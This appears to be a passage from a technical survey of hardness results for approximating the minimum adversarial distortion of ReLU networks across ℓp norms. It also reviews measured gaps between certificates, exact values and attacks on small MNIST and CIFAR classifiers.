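- In ℓp with finite p ≥ 1, the sum of the |xj|^p is greater than OPT, so the size of the change is greater than OPT^(1/p). The smallest cover gives (1 + η) · OPT^(1/p), which is as close to that as we like. So r0 = OPT^(1/p), which for ℓ1 is OPT.
- In ℓ∞, at least one input is above 1, so the size is greater than 1, and the smallest cover gives 1 + η. So r0 = 1 for every set-cover instance.

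| Norm | r0 | Three-set example | Bit strings, 1,023 elements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ0 | OPT | 2 | 10 |
| ℓ1 | OPT | 2 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | √OPT | √2, or about 1.41 | 3.16 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The lower threshold in Weng and colleagues' published network multiplies the value in every norm except ℓ0 by 1 − 1/d, which doesn't affect the comparison between norms.

### What remains of the gap

Suppose it is hard to distinguish set-cover instances with OPT ≤ k from instances with OPT > αk. In ℓp, the corresponding networks have r0 ≤ k^(1/p) in the first case and r0 > α^(1/p) · k^(1/p) in the second, so the gap shrinks from α to α^(1/p). Since α is about ln n, the reduction rules out approximation only within a factor of about √(ln n) for ℓ2, and it rules out nothing for ℓ∞.

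For n = 10,000 elements, the leading terms are as follows.

| Norm | Gap | Value for n = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | ln n | 9.2 |
| ℓ2 | (ln n)^(1/2) | 3.0 |
| ℓ3 | (ln n)^(1/3) | 2.1 |
| ℓ10 | (ln n)^(1/10) | 1.25 |
| ℓ∞ | none | 1 |

The ℓ2 gap doesn't reach 10 until n is about 10^43.

A better analysis of the same network can't improve the square root, because the greedy attack raises at most about ln n times as many inputs as necessary. In ℓ2, its adversarial example is therefore at most about √(ln n) times as far away as the nearest one. So √(ln n) is the right approximation factor for these networks in ℓ2, as ln n is in ℓ1.

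Changing the norm weakens the hardness result less for networks with on/off inputs. The padded network described earlier shows that the minimum distortion is hard to approximate within a factor of N^c for every constant c. In ℓp the factor becomes N^(c/p), but the result is just as strong because c can be as large as we like. In ℓ∞, approximating the minimum distortion is almost meaningless because every change to an on/off input has size 1.

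### Moving every input at once

In ℓ1, each chosen set adds 1 to the distance. In ℓ2, each set adds less than the one before. The first adds 1, the second about 0.41 and the hundredth about 0.05. In ℓ∞, only the first set adds to the distance, because an attacker who is allowed to raise one input slightly above 1 can raise all of them by the same amount. Doing so chooses every set and therefore covers every element. For the bit-string instance, choosing all 1,023 sets requires a distance of 1,023 in ℓ1, about 32 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞.

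An ℓ∞ ball is a cube, and at each of its corners every input coordinate has changed by the full radius, whereas at a corner of an ℓ1 ball only one coordinate has changed.

So the ℓ∞ problem is easy for this network, as it is for every monotonic ReLU network. If raising an input never lowers F, then F is largest within ℓ∞ distance r of x at the corner where every input has increased by r. These corners form a line as r grows, and searching along it finds r0 to any desired accuracy. But in ℓ1, the minimum distortion is hard to approximate even for monotonic networks with two hidden layers.

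Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, found a similar split between norms for ensembles of decision stumps. A decision stump compares one feature with a threshold and outputs one of two numbers, and an ensemble adds up the outputs of many stumps. In ℓ∞, each feature can move independently to its most damaging value within the radius, so exact verification takes polynomial time. For finite p > 0, the radius limits the combined change across features, so choosing which thresholds to cross is a knapsack problem. An item's weight is the p-th power of the distance to a threshold, and its value is the resulting drop in the score. Wang and colleagues prove that exact verification is NP-complete in this case.

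In ℓ0, the minimum distortion of a stump ensemble is again easy to compute. The damage from changing different features adds up, so we can compute the most damage that changing each feature alone can do, then change the features that do the most. In a cover network, the damage from changing one feature depends on which others are changed, because choosing a set helps only if it contains elements that the other chosen sets miss.

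### A cover network for every norm

The gap disappears in ℓ∞ because of how this particular network works, not because the ℓ∞ problem is easy in general. One additional input z, which acts as a budget, is enough to restore it. Let

F(x, z) = min(m(x) − 1, z − ReLU(x1) − ... − ReLU(xd)).

The output is positive only if the chosen sets form a cover and z is larger than the sum of the positive inputs. At the origin, F = −1.

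Suppose F(x, z) > 0. The inputs above 1 belong to a cover, so the ReLU terms add up to more than OPT, and z must be larger still. The change to z alone is therefore greater than OPT, whatever the norm. In the other direction, we can raise the inputs of a smallest cover to 1 + η and z to slightly more than (1 + η) · OPT. In ℓ∞ only the largest change counts, which is the change to z, so

r0 = OPT.

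In ℓ2, r0 = √(OPT² + OPT), which lies between OPT and OPT + 1/2. In ℓ1, r0 = 2 · OPT. For the three-set example, r0 is 2 in ℓ∞, about 2.45 in ℓ2 and 4 in ℓ1.

So, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of (1 − ε) ln n in any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The published proof doesn't establish this for every norm, although people often misremember the theorem as covering them all.

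The new network is not monotonic, because raising an input uses up the budget. If it were monotonic, the ℓ∞ problem would be easy. The construction also works when inputs must lie between 0 and 1. If we lower the threshold from 1 to 1/(d + 1), r0 is OPT/(d + 1) in ℓ∞, which is below 1.

One hidden layer is enough here too. We take the one-layer cover network from the previous section, with B ≥ 1, add the input z, and subtract one more neuron, ReLU(x1 + ... + xd − z), from the output.

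- Setting the inputs of a smallest cover to 1 and z to OPT gives an output of 1/2, so r0 ≤ OPT in ℓ∞.
- If the output is positive, the inputs that round to 1 still form a cover. With D as the total rounding distance, the inputs add up to at least OPT − D. The new neuron must be below 1/2 − D, so z is greater than OPT − 1/2.

In ℓ∞, r0 is therefore between OPT − 1/2 and OPT, and rounding it up gives OPT.

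On real inputs, convexity makes the minimum distortion of the on/off network with sums easy to compute in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but in ℓ0 the problem is as hard as set cover. If F is positive, every hi is below 1, so every element lies in some set with a positive input. The sets with positive inputs therefore form a cover, so at least OPT inputs have changed.

The next table gives the factor, up to lower-order terms, that each network rules out for polynomial-time algorithms.

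| Network | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sums, on real inputs | ln n | easy | easy | easy |
| Maximum and minimum | ln n | ln n | √(ln n) | easy |
| Maximum and minimum with a budget | ln n | ln n | ln n | ln n |

Hardness for ℓ∞ can also be proved without set cover. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* proves that exact verification with one hidden layer is hard on any input set that contains an open set, such as a ball in any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1.

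The Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a change in the input can change the output, is also hard to compute. Fast-Lip, the second certifier of Weng and colleagues, uses an upper bound on this rate near the starting input. Froese and colleagues prove that computing the constant is NP-hard in every ℓp norm, including ℓ∞, for networks with one hidden layer. They also cite a result by Jordan and Dimakis for two hidden layers. In ℓ1 and ℓ∞, it is NP-hard even to approximate the constant within a factor of L^(1−ε), where L is the length of the network's description.

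### The norms used in practice

Most verification benchmarks use ℓ∞ balls or other boxes, in which each input varies within its own interval. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmarks used in the annual competition for verification programs, and none of the descriptions specifies an ℓ0, ℓ1 or ℓ2 ball. Several name ℓ∞. A benchmark of small vision transformers allows every pixel value to change by up to 1/255, and a benchmark of networks trained for robustness uses radii from 1/255 to 8/255. Instead of a norm ball, a text benchmark uses the smallest box that contains the numerical encodings of a sentence's paraphrases and misspellings.

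Two of the benchmarks fix in advance which inputs can change. One perturbs anything from a single pixel to the whole image, and the other, which predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts, perturbs between 2 and 16 inputs. Neither is an ℓ0 problem, because in an ℓ0 problem the attacker chooses which inputs to change, and that choice is the hard part in a cover network.

The competition also includes SAT ReLU, a benchmark of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, with up to 100 variables each, written as networks with one hidden layer. The inputs range from 0 to 1, so the input set is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2 around the point where every input is 1/2. A second output rules out inputs other than 0 and 1. A verifier that was always fast on boxes would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

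Weng and colleagues tested their certifiers in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. They compared the bounds with exact distortions only in ℓ∞, because that is the norm Reluplex handles. Their theorem is about ℓ1, where they could compare the bounds only with attacks and other estimates.

ℓ0 and ℓ1 are better models of an attacker who changes a few inputs a lot. Wang and colleagues recommend ℓ0 when an attacker can alter only a few features. They also point out that a model that is robust in ℓ∞ may still be vulnerable to imperceptible changes in other norms.

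In principle, an ℓ∞ verifier can also solve ℓ0 problems. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) explains that an ℓ0 ball of radius t splits into boxes, one for each set of t pixels. But there are far too many boxes to check one at a time. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, according to *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026). Verifiers therefore look for larger sets of pixels that they can verify in one go, chosen so that every set of five lies inside at least one. Choosing these larger sets is itself a set-cover problem, with the sets of five pixels as its elements.

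Even so, an earlier verifier of this kind, Calzone, often failed to finish within five hours when five pixels could change. FocusBranch also uses subproblems that require only some of the changed pixels to come from a given set. In five-pixel tests on small image classifiers, Deng and colleagues verified 87.2% of the candidate instances on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 85.9% on convolutional ones. The best previous verifier reached 42.5% and 61.4%, respectively.

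ℓ0 and ℓ1 are also closely related geometrically. An ℓ0 ball isn't convex, which is a problem for certifiers that rely on linear bounds. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, determined the smallest convex set that contains it. If each input ranges from −1 to 1 and the starting input is the origin, this set is the part of the ℓ1 ball of radius t that lies inside the box.

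Dropping either the ℓ1 ball or the box can loosen the bounds. Suppose t = 2 and a linear function has weights 5, 3 and 1. Over the ℓ0 ball, its largest value is 5 + 3 = 8, from the two largest weights. Over the ℓ1 ball alone, it is 2 · 5 = 10, reached by moving the first input to 2, and over the box alone, it is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen built the exact bound into the leading ℓ0 verifier of the time, which made the verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks.

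## Networks that may have no adversarial example

Every cover network has an adversarial example, because an attacker can always choose all the sets. A general ReLU network may have none, since its output may be zero or negative for every input. Deciding whether a network has an adversarial example is NP-hard, and any algorithm that approximates r0 has to decide it. For general networks, approximating r0 is therefore NP-hard even within factors much larger than ln n.

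### Positivity

The positivity problem is to decide whether a given network f has a positive output for at least one input. The problem has no starting input and no limit on distance.

Froese and colleagues proved in 2024 that positivity is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer, one output and no biases (the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums). They start from the problem of deciding whether a graph with positive or negative integer edge weights has a cut of positive weight. A cut splits the vertices into two groups, and its weight is the total weight of the edges between the groups.

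The network has one input for each vertex and computes

f(x) = sum over all edges ij of wij · |xi − xj|.

Each absolute value takes two neurons, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). If we set the inputs to 1 on one side of a cut and to 0 on the other, f equals the weight of the cut, so a cut with positive weight gives a positive output.

Conversely, if no cut has positive weight, f(x) can't be positive for any input x. As a threshold t rises from below the smallest xi to above the largest, the vertices above it and those below it form a cut at each value of t. The threshold separates i from j over an interval of length |xi − xj|, so f(x) is the sum of the weights of these cuts, each multiplied by the length of the interval in which it occurs.

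Both outcomes can occur on a triangle with vertices a, b and c. If edge ab has weight 3 and the other two edges have weight −2, separating a from b and c gives a cut of weight 3 − 2 = 1, so f is positive at (1, 0, 0). If the two negative weights are −4 instead, the three cuts have weights −1, −1 and −8, and f is never positive.

Finding a positive cut is hard because the densest-cut problem reduces to it. The densest-cut problem asks for a cut that maximizes the share of pairs on opposite sides that are joined by an edge. To test whether some cut has a share above p/q, we give every joined pair the weight q − p and every other pair the weight −p. A cut then has positive weight exactly when its share is above p/q.

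Earlier hardness proofs needed more outputs, more layers, or a condition on exact output values. According to Froese and colleagues, the reduction of Katz and colleagues uses a network with one hidden layer but at least d + 1 outputs for d inputs. Sälzer and Lange's repaired version keeps the single hidden layer but has to require outputs of exactly 0. The published network of Weng and colleagues has one output but gets deeper as the instance grows.

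Positivity can also be stated geometrically. A zonotope is the set of all sums that take one point from each of several line segments. Scale the neurons so that every output weight is 1 or −1, and draw a segment from the origin to each neuron's weight vector. The neurons with output weight 1 give a zonotope Z+, and the others give Z−. The output f(x) is how far Z+ reaches in the direction x minus how far Z− does, so f is positive somewhere exactly when Z+ isn't contained in Z−. Adrian Kulmburg and Matthias Althoff proved in 2021 that zonotope containment is coNP-hard. Froese and colleagues acknowledge that this implies their result, but consider their own reduction more direct.

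### No finite factor

(The sources don't state the consequences for r0 in this section. They are worked out here.)

A network without biases scales with its input: f(λx) = λf(x) for every λ ≥ 0. Froese and colleagues use this to shrink a positive input into any small ball. For r0, it is more useful to subtract 1 from the output. Let

F(x) = f(x) − 1,

with the origin as the starting input, so that F = −1 there. Let M be the maximum of f over the unit ball of whatever norm we are using. By scaling, the maximum of f over the ball of radius r is rM.

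- If f is positive somewhere, then M > 0, and F first becomes positive just beyond r = 1/M. So r0 = 1/M.
- If f is positive nowhere, then F is at most −1 everywhere, and there is no adversarial example at any distance. So r0 is infinite.

Suppose an algorithm guarantees a lower bound L with r0/α ≤ L ≤ r0, for some finite α. In the first case r0 is finite, so L is finite. In the second, r0/α is infinite, so L is infinite. Checking whether L is finite therefore decides positivity. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates r0 within any finite factor, even for networks with one hidden layer and even if the factor depends on the network.

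The argument works in every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1, including ℓ∞. It also works in ℓ0, because scaling an input up doesn't change how many nonzero entries it has.

In terms of zonotopes, M is the greatest dual-norm distance from a point of Z+ to Z−. The minimum distortion is large when Z+ extends only slightly beyond Z−, and infinite when Z− contains Z+.

For the triangle, with weights 3, −2 and −2, f(x) is at most |xa − xb|, with equality whenever xc lies between xa and xb. The last column of the table below gives the radius that Fast-Lin certifies using pairs of parallel lines.

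| Norm | M | r0 | Certified by Fast-Lin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| ℓ2 | √2 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

Fast-Lin's radius is too small by a factor of 3 in each norm. If we change the negative weights to −4, the network no longer has any adversarial example, but Fast-Lin certifies the same radii, so its approximation ratio becomes infinite. The radii stay the same because Fast-Lin's lower bound for each absolute value is 0, so the negative edges contribute nothing and only the edge with weight 3 affects the result.

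### When an adversarial example always exists

One possible objection is that this argument relies on networks whose minimum distortion is infinite. A classifier that never changes its answer is of little use, and an algorithm could still have a good approximation guarantee for every network that does have an adversarial example.

To meet the objection, add one input z and one neuron:

F(x, z) = f(x) − 1 + K · ReLU(z − R),

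where K and R are positive. Raising z alone to just above R + 1/K makes F positive, so an adversarial example always exists, and we even know where one is. (One of the existing inputs could play the part of z if K is large enough to outweigh f.)

If f is never positive, an adversarial example requires z > R + 1/K, so r0 = R + 1/K. If f comes from a graph with a positive cut, there is a much closer adversarial example. The cut has weight at least 1 because the weights are integers. Setting the inputs to 1/2 on one side of the cut and −1/2 on the other makes f at least 1, and scaling these inputs up slightly makes F positive. This requires a distortion of d/2 in ℓ1 and no more than that in the other norms.

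So r0 is either at most d/2 or more than R, and deciding which is NP-hard. R is a single number in the network that we can choose freely, and it can be exponentially large with only polynomially many digits. Setting R = d · 2^p(N) shows that, for any polynomial p, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees an approximation factor of 2^p(N) unless P = NP, even when every network has an adversarial example.

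Restricting the range of the inputs doesn't help either. If they must lie between −1 and 1, we can shrink the small distance instead of enlarging the big one:

F(x, z) = K · f(x) − 1 + 4 · ReLU(z − 1/2).

Without a positive cut, r0 = 3/4. With one, r0 is at most d/(2K).

Both versions need very large numbers to get an exponential gap, and this is unavoidable. Suppose F changes by at most Λ per unit of distance, and we know of an adversarial example at distance D from the starting input x. Then

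|F(x)|/Λ ≤ r0 ≤ D,

so an algorithm that simply reports the left-hand side has a ratio of at most DΛ/|F(x)|. An exponential gap therefore requires a network that is exponentially steep, or whose nearest known adversarial example is exponentially far away.

Setting R = d · N^c and leaving the rest of the network unchanged gives a gap of N^c and requires only moderate numbers. For 10,000 neurons, ln N is about 9.2, while the square root of N is 100.

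### Networks with few inputs

In the graph reduction, the number of inputs grows with the instance. For a small fixed number of inputs d, listing the roughly N^d linear regions is still fast, but a better algorithm would have a running time without d in the exponent. Froese and colleagues show in the September 2026 version of *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that such an algorithm probably doesn't exist.

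They start from a graph whose vertices have k colors, and ask whether it contains one vertex of each color such that all k are joined to each other. The network has only k inputs, one per color. Every vertex gets its own whole number, and the numbers are chosen so that all sums of two of them are different. The output is a sum of narrow spikes of height 1:

- for each vertex, a spike where the input for its color is within 1/8 of its number;
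- for each edge, a spike where the two inputs for its endpoints' colors add up to within 1/4 of the sum of its endpoints' numbers.

Suppose there are two red vertices numbered 1 and 2, two blue ones numbered 4 and 8, and a single edge, between 2 and 4. At the input (2, 4), both vertex spikes have height 1. The inputs add up to 6, which is the edge's sum, so the edge spike also has height 1 and the output is 3. At (1, 4), the inputs add up to 5. No edge has that sum, so the output is only 2.

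In general, the maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph contains the k vertices, and at least 1 less otherwise. Subtracting k + k(k − 1)/2 − 1 therefore makes the output positive for some input exactly when the graph contains them. The network needs three neurons for each vertex and each edge. Froese and colleagues then remove the biases by adding an input y and multiplying each hidden-layer bias by y and the output bias by |y|.

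The result is a bias-free network with k + 1 inputs and one hidden layer. Positivity is therefore W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, which means that an algorithm running in time g(d) times a fixed power of the network's size, for any function g, is unlikely to exist. Subtracting 1 from the output, as before, extends this to r0: no such algorithm is likely to achieve any finite approximation factor. Each further hidden layer moves positivity up at least one level in the same hierarchy of classes. (Froese and colleagues also derive explicit running-time bounds from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm refuted in October 2026, after this version of their paper. The NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness proofs don't use the hypothesis.)

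The same paper also considers approximating a network's maximum output over a polyhedron, a region bounded by linear inequalities. Verifiers such as Fast-Lin compute upper bounds on this maximum. Approximating it within any factor is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. An answer that is correct up to some positive factor has the right sign, so it would settle whether the maximum is positive, which is already NP-hard to decide. Froese and colleagues credit the NP-hardness to the earlier work on positivity and add the W-hardness result.

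If the number of hidden layers can grow, a single input is enough for NP-hardness. The first layers extract the input's base-n digits, one per layer. Each digit is the index of a variable to set to true, and the remaining layers evaluate a logical formula.

The hardness of deciding positivity also strengthens the result of Jordan and Dimakis on approximating Lipschitz constants. Applying one more ReLU to the output of f gives a network with two hidden layers that is constant exactly when f is positive nowhere. The network's Lipschitz constant is 0 in that case and positive otherwise, so approximating it within any finite factor is at least as hard as deciding whether f is positive anywhere.

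### Narrow networks with a single input

Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that verification is NP-complete even for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four neurons in each hidden layer. The reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses into a network whose number of layers is proportional to mn.

The whole truth assignment has to fit into one real number. Bournez and colleagues write it in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. "True, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Numbers that start with the digit 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. The gap between these ranges, which ordinary binary digits don't leave, allows a continuous function to compute the first digit.

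The network goes through the clauses one at a time. For each clause it sets a flag to "unsatisfied", reads the n digits in turn, and clears the flag if any of them satisfies the clause. It moves each digit to the end of the number after reading it, so the number is back in its original form before the next clause.

This works for the 2^n valid numbers, but the input can be any real number between 0 and 1, so the network also has to test validity using only a few neurons. The test repeatedly applies the function that maps x to 4x − 1 between 1/4 and 1/2, to 4x − 3 between 3/4 and 1, and to 1 everywhere else. Each application removes one valid digit, while an invalid digit sends the value to 1, where it stays. After n applications, the result is 0 exactly at the valid numbers. A ReLU network can't reproduce the jumps in this function, so it uses steep ramps of width ε instead. The ramps create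 false zeros, but only very close to valid numbers with fewer digits, and a filter fills in the missing digits. One of the four neurons carries the test result to the end, where the network adds it to the number of unsatisfied clauses.

The smallest output is 0 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1/2 otherwise. Subtracting the output from 1/4 and applying a ReLU gives a network whose largest output is either 1/4 or 0, so approximating the maximum within any factor is NP-hard here too. Bournez and colleagues use Håstad's theorem to prove that, for every constant η > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish a smallest output of 0 from one of at least (1/8 − η)m, a gap that grows with the formula.

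To get a statement about r0, let F be 1/4 minus the output and start at x = 0, which fails the validity test, so that F is at most −3/4. An adversarial example between 0 and 1 exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so once again no finite factor is possible. With a single input, all ℓp norms with p ≥ 1 measure the same distance, so this holds for all of them at once. (If the input can be any real number, two extra layers can first move it to the nearest point between 0 and 1.)

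The price of using so few neurons is extreme precision. The ramps have width

ε = 4^−(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2).

For 100 variables and 400 clauses, the network contains weights with about 145,000 decimal digits. Weights in floating-point networks have far fewer digits, so the result is much more relevant to exact algorithms and their guarantees than to any network one could train.

The problem is easy for networks with one neuron per layer, because their output is monotone in the input and has few linear pieces. Its complexity is open for networks with two or three neurons per layer and arbitrary inputs between 0 and 1.

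*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026), a companion paper from November, shows that verification is also NP-complete for networks with four inputs and four neurons per layer when the inputs are restricted to a region such as an ℓ∞ ball. If such a network is repeatedly applied to its own output, as happens when a neural controller steers a machine, it can simulate any computer program, so it is undecidable whether the network ever reaches a given set of states.

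### Monotone networks

Positivity is easy to decide for monotone networks. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, running the network once with every input at 1 is enough. So the arguments above, whose networks are not monotone, can't show that the minimum distortion is hard to approximate for monotone networks. The set-cover reduction can, because it works even when it is easy to tell whether an adversarial example exists.

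| Networks | Known adversarial example | Factor ruled out unless P = NP | Norms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hidden layer | none | every finite factor | all |
| One hidden layer, with the added input z | near distance R | 2^p(N) for every polynomial p | ℓp with p ≥ 1 |
| Four neurons per layer, one input | none | every finite factor | ℓp with p ≥ 1 |
| Monotone cover networks | just beyond distance d | (1 − ε) ln n | ℓ1 |

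The last row has the weakest factor, but its networks are by far the best behaved. In the min-max cover network, F is −1 at the origin and changes by at most 1 when the inputs change by a total of 1. Raising all d inputs slightly above 1 always gives an adversarial example. So we know without any computation that r0 lies between 1 and d, and even an algorithm that always answers 1 has a ratio of at most d. Narrowing that range is hard. An attacker knows that raising more inputs never makes a successful attack fail, but still can't efficiently find out how few are enough.

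Although ln n is the exact answer for cover networks, it isn't the limit for monotone networks in general. We can nest cover networks inside one another. (This construction is also worked out here.) Take the function m from the min-max network, and replace each of its d inputs with the output of a separate copy of m that has d inputs of its own:

F = m(m(first block), ..., m(last block)) − 1.

The output is positive exactly when the blocks whose value is above 1 correspond to a cover. That takes at least OPT blocks, and each of them needs at least OPT inputs above 1. Therefore

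r0 = OPT²

in ℓ1. For the three-set example, the nested network has nine inputs in three blocks, and its output is positive when at least two blocks have at least two inputs above 1. So r0 is 4 instead of 2.

Squaring OPT also squares the gap, from about ln n to about (ln n)². With t levels of nesting, the gap is about (ln n)^t. The hard set-cover instances have so few sets that the extra copies hardly change ln N. Approximating the ℓ1 distortion of monotone networks within a factor of (1 − ε)(ln N)^t is therefore NP-hard for every fixed t. The nested networks remain monotone and no steeper than before, and they have an adversarial example just beyond distance d^t.

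## Trained image classifiers with measured distortions

Trained networks are not built from set-cover instances, so no formula gives their r0. The only way to learn how far off a certificate or an attack is on one of them is to compute r0 exactly. Researchers have done this since 2017, nearly always on small classifiers for two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10 contains small color photographs with 3,072 input values each. The distances below are for pixel values with a range of 1.

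### The measurements of 2018

Weng and colleagues published one such comparison in the same paper as their theorem. For each network, they took 100 random test images, picked a wrong class at random for each image, and averaged each method's value for the distance to that class. The exact values come from Reluplex, which they ran only in ℓ∞ and which could handle only MNIST networks with fewer than 100 neurons. The certificate column gives the better result from their two certifiers, Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip.

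| Network | Norm | Certificate | Exact | Attack | Attack ÷ certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 | ℓ∞ | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 | 2.6 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 | ℓ∞ | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 | 3.5 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 | ℓ1 | 4.86 | none | 11.5 | 2.4 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | ℓ1 | 1.58 | none | 17.2 | 11 |
| CIFAR, 7 layers of 1,024 | ℓ∞ | 0.0013 | none | 0.0218 | 16 |
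| CIFAR, 7 layers of 1,024 | ℓ1 | 0.86 | none | 22.2 | 26 |

In the two rows with exact values, the certificate was too low by a factor of 2.5 for the 2-layer network and 3.0 for the 3-layer network, while the attack was too high by only 4 and 19 percent. Most of the interval between certificate and attack therefore lay below r0. A much slower certifier based on linear programs gave only a slightly higher bound on the 2-layer network (0.0319 instead of 0.0309).

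The 7-layer CIFAR network has the widest interval in ℓ1, with a factor of 26, which is larger than ln N. The network has 6,144 hidden neurons if the output counts as one of the seven layers, as in the paper's definitions, and 7,168 if it doesn't, so ln N is 8.7 or 8.9. A factor larger than ln N here is not evidence for the theorem.

For one thing, 26 is not an approximation ratio. The average r0 lies somewhere between 0.86 and 22.2, so the certificate may be off by a factor of 26, or it may be nearly exact and the attack poor. (A sampling-based estimate called CLEVER, which guarantees nothing, came out at 8.6. That suggests the certificate is responsible for a good part of the gap.)

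More importantly, the theorem is about guarantees over all networks, and a loose method can do badly even on an easy one. Take the linear classifier F = x1 + ... + x3072 − 1, starting from the origin. It has no hidden neurons, and in ℓ1 its r0 is 1. The lazy certifier from the first section, which lets every input move by the full radius at once, would certify only 1/3,072. Nobody would conclude from a ratio of 3,072 that linear classifiers are hard. (The example is made up for this purpose.)

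A small ratio, such as the 2.4 on the 2-layer MNIST network in ℓ1, wouldn't contradict the theorem either, because the hard networks need not be ones anyone has trained.

### Exact values by mixed-integer programming

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed r0 with a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose bounds show that the value z entering a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0. The program gets a variable y for the neuron's output and a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with these constraints:

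- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z;
- y ≤ u·a;
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The constraints force y = 0 if a = 0 and y = z if a = 1, so a records whether the neuron is on. Fixing every a gives the linear program for a single on/off pattern. The solver avoids going through the patterns one at a time by letting some of the a's take fractional values. This gives a lower bound on the distance for many patterns at once, and the solver drops them all if the bound exceeds the distance of an adversarial example it has already found.

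A neuron needs no such variable if its bounds show that it is always on or always off for the inputs under consideration. Tjeng and colleagues call such a neuron stable. Their program first computes bounds with fast interval arithmetic, then solves linear programs for tighter bounds only on the neurons not yet shown to be stable.

On the small MNIST networks of Weng and colleagues, the program finished on every image in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and in ℓ∞ it was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex. It confirmed that the best certificate in ℓ∞ was less than half of the true distortion, and it found significant gaps in the other two norms as well. The gaps were wider for the deeper network. (Tjeng and colleagues count these networks as having two and three hidden layers, where the definition of Weng and colleagues gives one and two.)

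Checking only whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed radius is feasible for larger networks. Tjeng and colleagues ran this check on whole test sets, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. Each network had undergone some form of robust training, which tends to make neurons stable.

| Network | ReLUs | Not provably stable, on average | Mean time | Images undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
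| MNIST, two hidden layers | 400 | 55 | 4 s | none |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 16.45% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 4 s | none |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 3.00% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 0.01% |
| CIFAR, residual | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s | 0.31% |

(The radius is 0.1 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR, both in ℓ∞.)

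The total number of ReLUs is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. A sixth of the images were left undecided for the network with one hidden layer and 500 neurons, but almost none were for a network 200 times as large. The number of neurons that aren't provably stable is a better guide, although the last row doesn't fit it. Part of the explanation is that bounds alone ruled out about seven of the nine rival classes on the CIFAR network and none on the 500-neuron network. The CIFAR network also misclassified 73 percent of the test images, and those need no search. Among the images it classified correctly, a little over 1 percent were undecided.

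Exact answers at a fixed radius also show how many adversarial examples an attack misses. Tjeng and colleagues compared their program with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that starts at a random point within the radius and repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. On the small convolutional network trained for a radius of 0.1, the exact search found that 4.38 percent of the test images were misclassified or had an adversarial example within that radius, while PGD found 4.11 percent. For a network with the same architecture trained for a radius of 0.4, the figures were 48.98 and 39.22 percent. This second network misclassified 26.13 percent of the images without any attack, so PGD failed on about 43 percent of the correctly classified images that had an adversarial example within the radius, compared with 11 percent at the smaller radius.

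PGD's success rate fell sharply for images whose r0 was close to the radius. An attack that overshoots r0 by 5 percent fails this kind of test only on images whose r0 is within about 5 percent of the radius. If many images fall in that range, an attack can estimate r0 closely and still often be wrong about whether an adversarial example exists within the radius.

### How far attacks overshoot

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured the overshoot directly. They trained an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 24 neurons and about 20,000 weights, then trained a second copy on adversarial examples to make it more robust. For ten images and all nine wrong classes they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimizes the distance plus a penalty for not reaching the target class. Starting from the attack's distance, they ran Reluplex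 in a binary search until they knew the minimum to within 0.001. (For the ordinary network, where the average minimum in ℓ∞ was 0.038, that is a precision of nearly 3 percent.)

In the cases where Reluplex finished, the attack's ℓ∞ distortion was within 11.6 percent of the minimum on average, on both networks. In ℓ1 it was within 6.3 percent on the adversarially trained network. The ℓ1 figure for the ordinary network was 34.9 percent, but Reluplex finished only six of those 90 cases, and Carlini and colleagues draw no conclusion from them.

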